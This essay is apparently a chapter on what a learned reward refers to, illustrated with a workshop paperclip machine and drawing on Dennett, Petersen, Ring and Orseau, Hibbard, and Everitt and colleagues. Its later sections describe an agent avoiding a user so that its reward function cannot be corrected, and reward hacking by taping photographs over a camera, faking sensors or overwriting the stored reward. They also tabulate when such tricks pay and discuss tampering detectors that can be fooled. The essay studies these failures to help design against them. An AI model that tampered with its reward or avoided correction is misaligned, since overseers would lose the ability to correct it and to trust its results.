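While the machine is bolted to its bench with its camera out of reach, the goals of making paperclips and obtaining images of them rank the available policies in the same order, so on Abel and Ho's account they have the same meaning. Abel and Ho give eating out less and cooking at home more as an example of goals with different representations but similar meanings. Once the machine can reach the lens, the paperclip and image goals rank taping differently. The existing reward function ranks taping highly because it yields 40 a round for hardly any work, and in that sense the function now expresses a preference for images.

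But this assumes that we start from the rewards and work out which preference they express. We could instead start from the designers' preference for making paperclips over taping, and ask which rewards would express it. The existing reward function would then be a mistranslation of that preference rather than a good expression of some other goal. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from the representation or from its meaning. They state exactly what would have to match for a reward to have the designers' meaning, but they do not say whose preferences count.

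### When observations are all the agent gets

The setting of *Settling the reward hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2023) appears to favour the image reading more directly. As Abel and Ho describe it, the agent receives only a stream of observations, and whatever it wants must show in how it steers that stream. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward function can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference obeys five axioms. Four are the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, such as the requirement that preferences not be circular. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns how the weight of an outcome changes when another step comes before it.

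None of the axioms concerns what the agent's observations are of. But if the agent has only observations to go on, it may seem that its preferences can only be about them. Suppose someone replaces the camera's view with a perfect video of paperclips being made at a workbench. The agent's observations are exactly what they would have been with real paperclips, so any reward that depends only on those observations must be the same for the fake as for the real thing.

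This limits what the reward can detect, but it does not follow that the reward is about the observations. Suppose a father hears about his daughter abroad only through letters. A forged letter would please him as much as a real one that read the same, and he sees the results of helping her only in later letters. He still wants her to be well, and he would refuse a forger's offer to supply cheerful letters for the rest of his life, even though they would be happier than the letters he would otherwise get.

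A reward can have the same structure. Let *h* be the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and let the reward be the expected number of paperclips on the bench, given that history:

*r*(*h*) = E[paperclips | *h*].

This reward depends only on the history. Suppose that in one history the machine bends wire forty times and then sees forty paperclips, while in another it sees its gripper bring a sheet of paper towards the lens and then sees the same forty paperclips. The final images are identical, but the first history might get a reward of 40 and the second a reward of 0. If a stranger installs the perfect fake overnight, the reward will be 40 and the estimate will be wrong, whereas on the image reading there would be nothing for it to be wrong about.

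So the setting does not force the image reading, although it guarantees that some mistakes will go unnoticed. Somebody still has to supply the rule that connects histories with paperclips, which is the hard part. The program in the workshop contains no such rule. It counts shapes in the latest image, so it would give 40 in all three cases.

### Reward as evidence of value

The father treats a letter as evidence of what he cares about, and one could treat a reward signal in the same way. Reinforcement learning usually treats reward as what the agent is supposed to maximise, so a high reward is itself success. In a 2026 slide presentation, de Font Reaulx recommends treating reward signals as information about what he calls basic value, not as what constitutes it. In his model, a hidden variable θ determines the basic value of things, and the agent tries to do well by that value while it learns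 about θ from its rewards.

The two readings lead to different behaviour when the lens is covered. Suppose the machine tries a new way of bending wire and thinks there is a 50% chance that it works and a 50% chance that it produces scrap. If the lens is clear, the probability of a high reward is 95% if the method works and 5% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a high reward then raises the machine's confidence that the method works from 50% to 95%. If the machine has taped a photograph over the lens, the reward will be high whether or not the method works, so its confidence stays at 50%. On the usual reading, the photograph made that round a success. On the evidential reading, the machine has learned nothing and has lost the use of its camera, so it has a reason to keep the lens clear.

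However, the calculation assumes that the machine knows what the reward is evidence of. If it took high rewards as evidence that images of paperclips are valuable, the photograph would be a good way to get something valuable. The record of rewards cannot correct this assumption, since Everitt and colleagues showed that opposite values can produce the same observations. Treating reward as evidence rules out the number reading, because evidence for a value is not the value itself, but it does not alone settle whether the reward is about paperclips or images of them.

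De Font Reaulx denies that it requires anything in the world to be valuable independently of what anyone wants. He says basic value is a quantity defined by its role in thought, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. If Kurt optimises for holiness, his pursuit of it can explain everything he does even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font Reaulx treats it as a further question whether anything makes Kurt's judgements of holiness accurate. That question is the important one for the designers, because they want to know whether real paperclips would make the machine's estimates accurate.

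A commenter on *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, a LessWrong post about how people's desires change as they learn, argues that people can be learning about their values only if there is a fact about those values which their beliefs gradually approach. The commenter accepts that desires shift but doubts that they converge on any such fact. Petersen raised a similar problem for machines. A learner seems to need some further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another, and it is unclear where that standard would come from. A paperclip machine whose estimates keep shifting may be getting closer to the truth about its reward, or it may just be changing.

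### What people's own rewards are about

People learn from rewards too, and they often seem to care about things beyond their own sensations. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers whether machines should aim at what human reward functions favour, so he has to say what a human reward function is. He starts from reward's role as feedback. On his account, a person's reward function describes an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive values, while injury and illness have negative ones. The function doesn't include ice cream, books or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value them.

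Butlin's examples are mostly things in the world, or at least in the body. But an innate disposition to value food works through the tongue and the stomach, so it could be a disposition to value sweetness or fullness. An artificial sweetener raises the same question for a person as the photograph does for the machine. Butlin notes that people do not perceive reward itself, so they have to infer it from what they can perceive and generate the reward signal in their own heads.

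This creates the boundary problem that arose for Schroeder's theory. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward signal is an input to the agent. Butlin describes an argument by Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the field, that this agent is only part of the organism, something like a little person inside the mind who receives signals from other parts of the brain. If Barto is right, electrical stimulation of the brain could give someone a life full of reward, with no food or friends. If the agent is instead the whole organism, one can say that stimulation produces the signal without the reward.

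If pleasure is reward, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one of simulated experience. Butlin points out that this does not follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward. A signal can be wrong, so a person who enjoys a simulated conversation with a friend may be getting a false report that they have company.

Butlin does not claim to know which of these views is correct, but he sees some grounds for optimism. If social rewards depend on real friendships, a life high in reward would have to include some. Psychologists also think people are naturally motivated to learn and explore, and some theorists suggest this is because progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a person would have to acquire knowledge and skills to get this reward, and could not get it by looking at the same pleasant picture every day.

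He also warns that people may not have a single reward function. Many researchers think the brain uses several systems to learn values, and these may respond to different things. One might respond to the taste of a meal and another to its effect on the body hours later, so the person would find two different things rewarding. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people choose, and they may have no reward function at all.

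## Can more senses and more kinds of reward fix the content?

People learn from many kinds of reward, and Petersen thinks that similar variety could help settle what a machine's reward is about. If the reward depends on a camera alone, it could be about paperclips or images of them. If the machine also earned reward for the feel of wire and the sound of clips landing on a pile, making paperclips would be the obvious way to earn all three rewards. He builds on Dennett's argument in *True Believers* (1981) that the more ways a system has of detecting something and dealing with it, the more definitely its states are about that thing.

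### A thermostat with an eye and an ear

We often predict what someone will do by working out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and assuming she will act on it. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy. He holds that if the strategy reliably predicts a thing's behaviour in many cases, the thing really is a believer, and its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation gives it. Interpreting a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there predicts nothing new, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

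A thermostat is a borderline case of something with beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks we credit it with too much if we say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, because nothing inside it is specific to heat. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler.

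Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms. Fewer interpretations of those states fit, until a single one is "practically (but never in principle)" dictated. Dennett borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated decodings that both make sense.

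*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a related reason to care about variety. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different sensory inputs, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that all these cases share and other behaviour lacks. The description "it wants food" covers them all. For an ordinary thermostat, a description of the switch covers every case, so saying that it wants something explains less. Shea's theory also requires some variety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it counts an outcome as robust only if a system produces it in response to different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also responds to light narrowly passes.

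Petersen applies the idea to a frog whose tongue shoots out only when an infrared sensor and its eye respond together. "Small dark moving spot" no longer explains why the frog snapped, because a cold pellet would not have triggered its tongue. He then adds smell, hearing, sharper and faster eyes, and a memory of what to snap at and what to ignore, which the frog can revise with experience. With each addition, there are fewer things the frog could plausibly be snapping at.

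How the frog responds to its failures is also evidence of what it is thinking about. If it keeps snapping at metal balls while someone bombards it with them, there is little reason to say that it is thinking about flies. That interpretation is more plausible if the frog leaves for a pasture with more flies. For a paperclip machine, the equivalent of leaving would be to move its camera when the paperclips in view turn out to be a photograph.

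### Is there a fact that interpretation misses?

Strong realists about belief disagree with Dennett about the cases that interpretation leaves open. As Dennett describes their view, a person either has a belief or doesn't, as with a virus, and observers can only make more or less reliable guesses. When someone is deceiving himself and no interpretation fits him well, strong realists say he still has particular beliefs that we have failed to find by interpreting him. Dennett says there is no fact about exactly which beliefs he has. But it is still an objective matter how well each interpretation predicts his behaviour, and whether two predict it equally well.

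Dennett later made the point with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where it cannot distinguish some quarter-balboa coins from quarters. Its new job is to accept the balboa coins, so accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. During the move, there may be a time when nothing determines which coin its accepting state is about. Most philosophers would be willing to say this about a vending machine, but Dennett says it about people too, because he thinks natural selection designed us much as engineers designed the machine. Fodor and other realists do not accept that what a person means depends on interpretation in this way.

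The realist can point to ordinary perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that you would not try to walk over to a chair and sit on it if you saw it as a pattern of firings in your retinas. Dennett can agree, since he thinks varied behaviour, such as walking around furniture and sitting on it, narrows down the interpretations. The two sides disagree about the interpretations that remain once all the behaviour is taken into account. Millikan and Neander hold that even a frog has a state with a definite content, although they disagree about what that content is.

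The encyclopedia also describes a compromise that Bergman proposed in 2021. He accepts that the frog's state has no fully definite content, but he thinks this indeterminacy is mild, more like vagueness, and gives reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires. This would explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog. Whether vagueness is tolerable in a machine depends on which cases it leaves unclear. The paperclip machine's owners could accept a goal that was vague about whether bent paperclips count, but they would worry more if it was vague about whether photographs count.

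### What the designers can ask if there is no fact

Even if Dennett is right that nothing settles whether the machine's goal is paperclips or images of them, the designers can still ask what it would do with a photograph and a roll of tape within reach. Two interpretations that predict the same behaviour at the bench may predict different behaviour in this situation, and what the machine does will then support one of them. A realist needs the answer too, because a goal alone doesn't determine behaviour. A machine whose goal is images may leave the tape alone because it has not learned what tape can do, and one whose goal is paperclips may put up the photograph to test its camera.

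The machine may also not yet have a preference between making paperclips and obtaining images of them. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is startled when the waiter asks how many. The customer never wanted a particular number, although he could name one if the waiter insisted. A learning machine might be in the same position when it first finds the tape. If it tries the photograph, perhaps by chance, and receives a reward of 40, it becomes more likely to use the photograph again. A test with learning switched on may therefore create the preference the designers were trying to detect. A test with learning switched off would show what the machine would do now, but not what it would do after a week with the photograph.

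The machine's behaviour might also follow no simple rule. It might tape up large photographs but not small ones, or tape them up only when the wire runs out. Neither "it wants paperclips" nor "it wants images" would then predict its behaviour well, and the designers would need a list of the conditions in which it cheats. So giving up the question about content doesn't make prediction easier, and one reason to attribute a goal is to predict behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

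### How to blend a goal

Petersen proposes building a machine whose goal is definite enough to be useful. He calls such an agent "miktotelic", from Greek words for a blended goal. The designers give it several simple rewards that are easy to specify and close to the machine's senses, hoping they will combine into a goal about something further away.

For the paperclip machine, the simple rewards might be for the sight of paperclips, the feel of wire passing through the intake and the tinkling of clips as they land on the pile. The designers then have to decide how to combine them. Petersen compares this to a decision that faced Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had an offer from Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored ten objectives and weighed them against each other. Petersen invents a version with three:

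| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Columbia scores higher on the unweighted total and Harvard scores higher if research matters most, so the choice depends on the weights. Petersen thinks such choices are hard because some combinations really are better than others, and people don't know which. He takes this as a sign that the simple values serve a further, vaguer one, something like happiness.

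A weighted total isn't enough by itself. Petersen says that if more comfort can always make up for less culture, the two might as well be a single value. Suppose a paperclip machine scores 30 for sight and nothing for feel or sound when it obtains an enormous photograph of paperclips, and 10 for each sense when it makes real ones. Both totals are 30, so the total gives the machine no reason to prefer making paperclips. If its reward is instead the lowest of the three scores, it gets 0 for the photograph and 10 for making paperclips.

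Petersen therefore adds constraints among the rewards. The machine might need to feel wire fairly constantly, see a pile only occasionally, and be assured that the world still has enough metal even less often. The reward for the motions of twisting and cutting might always have to outweigh the reward for seeing paperclips. If some reward stays too low for too long, a penalty could grow exponentially with the shortfall.

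The learner then looks for the policy that best satisfies all of this, which Petersen describes as a search for coherence. Planning the seating at a wedding is a similar problem. The host scores each pair of guests on how well they get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total for pairs at the same table. There are 92,378 ways to split twenty guests between two tables of ten, and the number grows so fast with the guest list that even a supercomputer can only aim for a good arrangement instead of the best one.

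In Petersen's version, the machine's beliefs and goals can both change to fit each other. He compares this to seeing a tiny flying elephant. If you have just taken a hallucinogen, you distrust your eyes, but if you are visiting a secret genetics laboratory, you may revise your view of what is possible. A goal can change in a similar way if it starts out vague. We might say that Ebenezer Scrooge wanted to hoard wealth and later wanted to spread good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and discovered that hoarding was a poor way to achieve it. Either way, Petersen is willing to say that Scrooge learned a new final value, something he seeks for its own sake.

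The last step should produce the intended content. Since the combined reward is hard to compute, the learner needs a shortcut, and it may find one by looking for what all the simple rewards have in common. Petersen's example is a machine that is supposed to maximise human happiness. To avoid the smiley faces that Yudkowsky warned about, he would reward it for smiles, laughter, cheerful whistling, ecstatic dancing, people's unprompted reports that they are happy, the absence of coercion and certain results from brain scans. While trying to balance these, the machine might come to suspect that one phenomenon lies behind most of them, and start to investigate it. Petersen claims only that this may happen, and he doesn't specify when there is such a phenomenon to find.

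### Evolution's recipe

Petersen thinks evolution used roughly this method on people. Few of us spend our days trying to spread our genes, but we find eating, sex and looking after children rewarding, and enough people reproduce as a result. He compares this to the computer game *The Sims*, in which the player keeps a simulated person happy by attending to hunger, company, the bladder, hygiene, energy and fun, all of which run down at once.

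This is an encouraging precedent for the idea that several nearby rewards can produce a goal about something beyond them. It is less encouraging for a designer who wants a particular goal, because the rewards may produce a different one. People have found ways to enjoy the reward for sex without reproducing, and Petersen says that our rewards together point at least as well to happiness as to reproduction. Petersen concludes that the designers of a powerful machine would have to do at least as well as aeons of natural selection.

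Petersen calls the main difficulty the recipe problem. Someone has to find the right simple rewards and the right mixture of them, normally by trial and error, as a cook develops a recipe. That works for a paperclip machine on a workshop bench, where a bad mixture wastes some wire. With a superintelligent machine, he expects no chance to try again after the first error. Testing the mixture on a weaker machine would be safer, but that machine might behave well only because it had not yet worked out how to fool its sensors.

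### Does the blend refer to the paperclips?

With a single camera, the reward chain runs in one line from the paperclips to the reward. If we add a touch sensor and a microphone, three lines branch out from the paperclips and join again where the reward function combines their signals. The lines separate at the paperclips, which gives someone proposing a theory of content a new reason to say that the reward is about paperclips.

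A learner may have a similar reason. Suppose a paperclip lands in half of 1,000 rounds, and each of three sensors correctly detects whether it did 99% of the time. A learner that treats the sensors as unrelated needs one bit per sensor per round to record their readings, or 3,000 bits in total. If it first records whether a paperclip landed, it needs one bit per round for that and about 0.08 bits for each sensor's possible error, or about 1,240 bits in total. Representing the paperclip therefore saves about 1,760 bits. With one camera there was no such saving, because the image was enough to predict the reward.

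However, the saving only gives the machine a reason to believe that paperclips exist, and it could still value them merely as a means to the three sensations. Petersen describes how AlphaZero learned in a few hours of chess to value its queen more than its knights. It valued the queen because having one usually helps to win, and it would sacrifice the queen whenever that won the game. A machine that valued paperclips this way would give them up as soon as something else produced the same sight, feel and sound more easily.

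Petersen answers that the blended goal starts out vague and the machine makes it more specific as it learns, so "paperclips" could become part of the goal itself. But the ordinary reinforcement-learning version of his proposal combines all the simple rewards into what he calls an "uber-reward number". Even if the rule behind that number is complicated and the best policy is impossible to compute exactly, the reward function still produces a definite number each round, and the learner can try to raise it without forming any view about what the designers wanted. Petersen also reports Bostrom's objection that such a learner acquires better estimates of what is useful to it, while its final goal stays the same.

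The goal might also be a combination of sensor states, such as this kind of image together with this kind of pressure and this kind of sound. Dretske relied on learning to rule out lists like "this sight or that sound". If the machine needs all its sensors at once, the list is joined by "and" instead of "or", but it is still about sensors. The infrared frog would snap at a warm pellet. Extra constraints make the list longer and more awkward to describe, which may make "paperclips" the more natural interpretation, but they do not rule the list out.

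Dennett's phrase "never in principle" allows for this. He discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except for some difference that visitors cannot detect, such as the chemistry of what people there call water. A Twin Earth for a thermostat is easy to invent, since almost anything that moves its sensor will do, but one for a person would have to be a nearly perfect copy of Earth. A set of good enough fakes is a Twin Earth for the paperclip machine. Adding senses makes the fakes harder to build, but never impossible.

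### What the fakes cost

Making fakes harder to build is useful even if it doesn't settle what the learned reward is about. Suppose making a paperclip takes the machine 1 unit of effort, and permanently faking any one sensor takes 200. Once the machine has faked every sensor, it receives the same rewards as before without making anything. Faking *k* sensors takes 200*k* units, so it saves effort only if the machine would otherwise have to make more than 200*k* paperclips. With three sensors, that is more than 600 paperclips.

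The machine may also be able to set the combined number directly, by changing the memory cell where the reward function stores it. Suppose this takes 500 units. The amount is the same however many sensors there are, because the reward function has already combined their signals into one number.

| Sensors | Cost of faking all of them | Cost of setting the number | Paperclips after which the cheaper trick pays |
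|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |

The third sensor adds only 100 units to the effort needed to cheat, and the next seven add nothing. At that point, the designers would do better to protect the memory cell. If they made changing the cell take 5,000 units, ten sensors would be worth having, because the easiest way to cheat would take 2,000.

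The sensors may also protect each other less than the table suggests. A single video with a soundtrack could supply both the sight and the sound. If the video took 250 units to make, the machine could fake all three sensors for 450 by adding a false feel of wire for 200. But fakes may need maintenance. If maintaining three separate fakes takes 0.25 units for every paperclip the machine doesn't make, it saves only 0.75 units each time, and it recovers the units it used to set up the fakes after 800 paperclips instead of 600. If maintenance takes 1 unit or more per paperclip, the machine never recovers them. A sensor that checks for something new each day may therefore protect better than several that always accept the same recording.

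These figures don't depend on what the reward is about. Suppose one machine's reward is about paperclips, another's is about the three sensations, and neither machine can reach the memory cell. Given an order for 500 paperclips, both bend wire, the second because this takes 500 units of effort and building the fakes takes 600. Given an order for 700, the second machine builds the fakes. If the designers then add a fourth sensor, it goes back to bending wire because the fakes now take 800, but its reward is still about sensations. The first machine would bend wire in all of these cases, even if the fakes took no effort.

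Designers who can't tell which machine they have may still want the fourth sensor, because it protects them in either case up to 800 paperclips. But they can't take 799 real paperclips as evidence that the machine cares about paperclips. They also need to know how much effort the easiest trick takes, and a clever machine may find one they have not thought of.

### Looking for disagreement among measurements

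Extra sensors can also alert overseers to tampering, because a machine that fakes some sensors may miss others, leaving readings that disagree. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied the harder cases in which every measurement looks good. They built four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements, and the task is to determine whether the outcome those measurements are meant to detect really happened.

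Each dataset consists of a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, which includes real and fake positives. In a fake positive, every measurement is positive even though the outcome did not happen. A detector sees the measurements during training but not the correct answers for the untrusted set, because overseers would not know those answers in practice.

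The first dataset consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each take a few actions that may change the list. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to always return positive. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 8,000 are real positives and 2,000 are fake, so an overseer who believed three positive measurements would be wrong one time in five.

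Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. Most of their techniques then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. One technique requires several measurements. In some untrusted examples the measurements disagree, which probably means that something like tampering has happened. The technique trains the probe to separate these examples from ones in which nobody tampered. They hope the probe will also detect successful tampering, where the measurements all agree.

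They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They also trained a model on the correct answers to serve as a ceiling.

| Dataset | Measurements | Outcome to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed name | The diamond is still there | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
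| Generated stories | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions | An AI in the story really makes its profit target | Probing for tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and references to films | The original text met a condition that triggers all three | Probing for tampering beat the baselines, but not by enough to approach the ceiling |
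| Function correctness | Results of test cases | A program is correct | No technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and the ceiling |

Roger and colleagues report in their summary table that four of the techniques came close to the ceiling on the diamonds, but they write in the text that none did. The result on function correctness is easier to explain. The language model was poor at predicting the test results, so its internal activity contained little information that the probes could use.

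Surprisingly, probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 on the generated stories, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. In the trusted cases, "the AI made its profit" and "the auditor will think so" were true together, just as paperclips and images of them occur together on an honest bench. The probes learned something that fitted those cases but ranked cases wrongly when only one of the two statements was true. A trusted set doesn't guarantee that a learner will pick up the intended concept, even when several measurements that look independent support it.

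These results are also limited because Roger and colleagues generated the discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI to tamper, and because their language models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They consider two of the datasets, text properties and function correctness, much less realistic because failed attempts at tampering leave no strong evidence. A working detector would let designers withhold reward for fakes, which would change what the machine learns. But the machine could then also earn reward by fooling the detector.

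### Several judges with one camera

Designers can also keep the single camera and use an ensemble, which is a group of reward models whose scores they combine, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. A reward model is a reward function trained on examples of people's judgements. The models may differ in their training examples or random starting points, so an image that wrongly gets a high score from one may not get a high score from the rest.

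Suppose each of five reward models accepts 10% of bad images, and their mistakes are independent. All five will then accept about one bad image in 100,000. This protects well against accidents but less well against a learner that searches for mistakes, because a learner that tries a million bad images can expect to find about ten that all five accept. In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent if the models learned from the same people. If User2 mistook a plastic strawberry for a real one and all five models trained on her labels, they may all accept plastic strawberries.

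An ensemble also can't make up for information that the camera doesn't provide. If a photograph produces the same pixels as a pile of forty real paperclips, each model would give both the same score, even in an ensemble of five hundred. To tell the photograph from the pile, the designers would need a sensor that responds to another difference between them, such as weight.

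## Can a goal be defined over paperclips instead of sensor data?

A weight sensor would expose the photograph, but the machine's reward would still depend on sensor readings, and a clever machine may find a way to fake those too. Another approach is for the machine to use its observations to work out what the world is like, and then maximise a score based on what it believes about the world instead of on the observations.

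### A box that rewrites observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its environment. The agent can program the box to turn any observation into any other. If the environment sends the observation *o* and the agent has given the box the program *d*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Petersen's photograph and his injected image both amount to the same simple program, which shows forty paperclips whatever is on the bench.

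Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. One is a reinforcement learner, whose reward is part of what it observes. It can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and it doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence and *m* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most *Pm* + (1 − *P*), so the agent will use the box once

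*P* > 1 / (2 − *m*).

If it expects an average reward of 0.6 from honest work, it needs to be about 71% sure.

A goal-seeking agent is no safer in this set-up, because it judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so the agent prefers to reach it early. If making a paperclip takes ten steps and programming the box to show a finished one takes three, the agent will use the box as soon as it gives the box's existence a probability above 2<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.8%. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for each correct prediction of its next observation, also uses the box, because it can easily predict a sequence that it wrote itself.

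Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and running its own program in the box can't teach it anything about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue, without a full proof, that an optimal agent of this kind will not use the box consistently. But such an agent is of little use for making paperclips, since it would study its environment instead.

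They also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner that uses the box already receives the maximum reward, so a change to its code could lower that reward but not raise it. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact.

### Scoring the believed world

People often judge the state of things they aren't observing. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the example of his dogs, who were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and their happiness was one of his motives. He therefore proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then compute its utility from the state of that model.

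Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the formulas for both kinds of agent. Let *B*(*s* | *a*) be the agent's probability that action *a* will lead to state *s* of the world, and *B*(*r* | *s*) its probability of then receiving the reward *r*. A reward maximiser chooses the action with the highest

*V*<sub>reward</sub>(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*,*r*</sub> *B*(*s* | *a*) *B*(*r* | *s*) *r*,

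while a utility agent with the utility function *u* chooses the action with the highest

*V*<sub>*u*</sub>(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *B*(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*).

Both agents may have the same beliefs about what their actions will do, but the reward they receive appears only in the first formula.

Suppose the machine can either spend the afternoon making paperclips or tape a photograph of forty paperclips over its camera lens. The wire may jam, or the tape may slip and leave the camera pointing at an empty bench.

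| Action | Outcome | Probability | Paperclips | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | The wire feeds properly | 0.90 | 40 | 40 |
| Make paperclips | The wire jams | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the lens | The tape holds | 0.95 | 0 | 40 |
| Cover the lens | The tape slips | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The reward maximiser expects a reward of 0.90 × 40 = 36 from making paperclips and 0.95 × 40 = 38 from covering the lens, so it covers the lens. A utility agent whose *u* is the number of paperclips expects 36 paperclips from making them and none from covering the lens, so it makes paperclips. It also predicts that the photograph would probably bring a reward of 40, but reward isn't part of *u*.

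Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to the two sides in a debate that the philosopher Robert Nozick started in 1974, when he imagined an experience machine that offers its user the most pleasant delusions. They add that the machine leaves its user useless to the real world, and conclude that a reinforcement learner would enter it while a utility agent would not.

Petersen notes an exception, since designers could give a utility agent a utility function that makes it enter. In the workshop, *u* could likewise be the number of paperclips in the camera's image, because what the image shows is also a fact about the state of the world. The values would then be 36 and 38 again, and the utility agent would tape up the photograph. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function of this kind, which scores a state by the reward that the sensors report in it, including any effect of tampering.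 Designers who score states rather than rewards can therefore define the goal over paperclips, but they still have to choose a utility function that does so.

Hibbard tested his proposal on two very small worlds. In one, three yes-or-no variables follow a fixed sequence, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard shows that once the agent has learned how this world works, it leaves its observations alone, because overwriting them wouldn't change the hidden variable and would make its guesses worse. Without accurate observations, the agent could miss a break in the pattern, and the chance of at least one break reaches 50% after about seventy steps.

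The agent keeps its view clear because it needs information. Hibbard points out that in a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and gains nothing from looking, so it has no reason to cover or uncover the lens. He also acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

His proposal needs an accurate model of the world, but this weakness is not unique to it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Inaccurate models cause many simpler failures before an agent tampers with its sensors.

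### Two places to tamper

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to find out where a design gives an agent a reason to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it optimises and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to something it optimises. The paperclip machine has at least three such paths:

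decision → paperclips → image → reward

decision → lens → image → reward

decision → reward function → reward

The owners want the machine to earn reward by the path through the paperclips. Taping up a photograph uses the path through the lens, which tampers with the reward function's input. Rewriting the program that computes the reward uses the remaining path, which tampers with the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues want to remove these two unwanted paths by changing what the agent optimises. Designers could also isolate or encrypt the reward process, but a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. The diagrams can rule incentives out but can't establish them, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

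Designers can protect the reward function by having the agent evaluate its predicted future with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Suppose the machine considers replacing its reward program with one that always outputs 1,000. It predicts that the bench would then stay empty, and its current program scores an empty bench at 0.

However, the machine may then try to stop its designers from correcting its program. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent's reward function wrongly rewards collecting rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function to reward diamonds. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later choices avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction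 and collects diamonds. The first design does, however, protect the reward function against accidental changes.

The agent can also treat what the user wants as something it can learn about but cannot influence. In one version, it infers her wishes from the data she provides. The designers must then specify how her data relate to her wishes, and the agent can't check their specification from experience because it never observes the intended reward. In another version, the agent works out what reward function she would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. It may then ignore a real correction that she would not have made under that policy.

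The machine can still tape up a photograph. Its present reward function gives 40 to an image of forty paperclips, even if the machine only predicts that image. To protect the function's input, Everitt and colleagues consider basing reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world with fake diamonds, such a function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. But a designer who already knows the right actions could program them directly.

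The other remedy, Hibbard's, defines the reward function over the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, so a machine that remembers taping up the photograph gets no reward. Designers can combine this remedy with those for the reward function.

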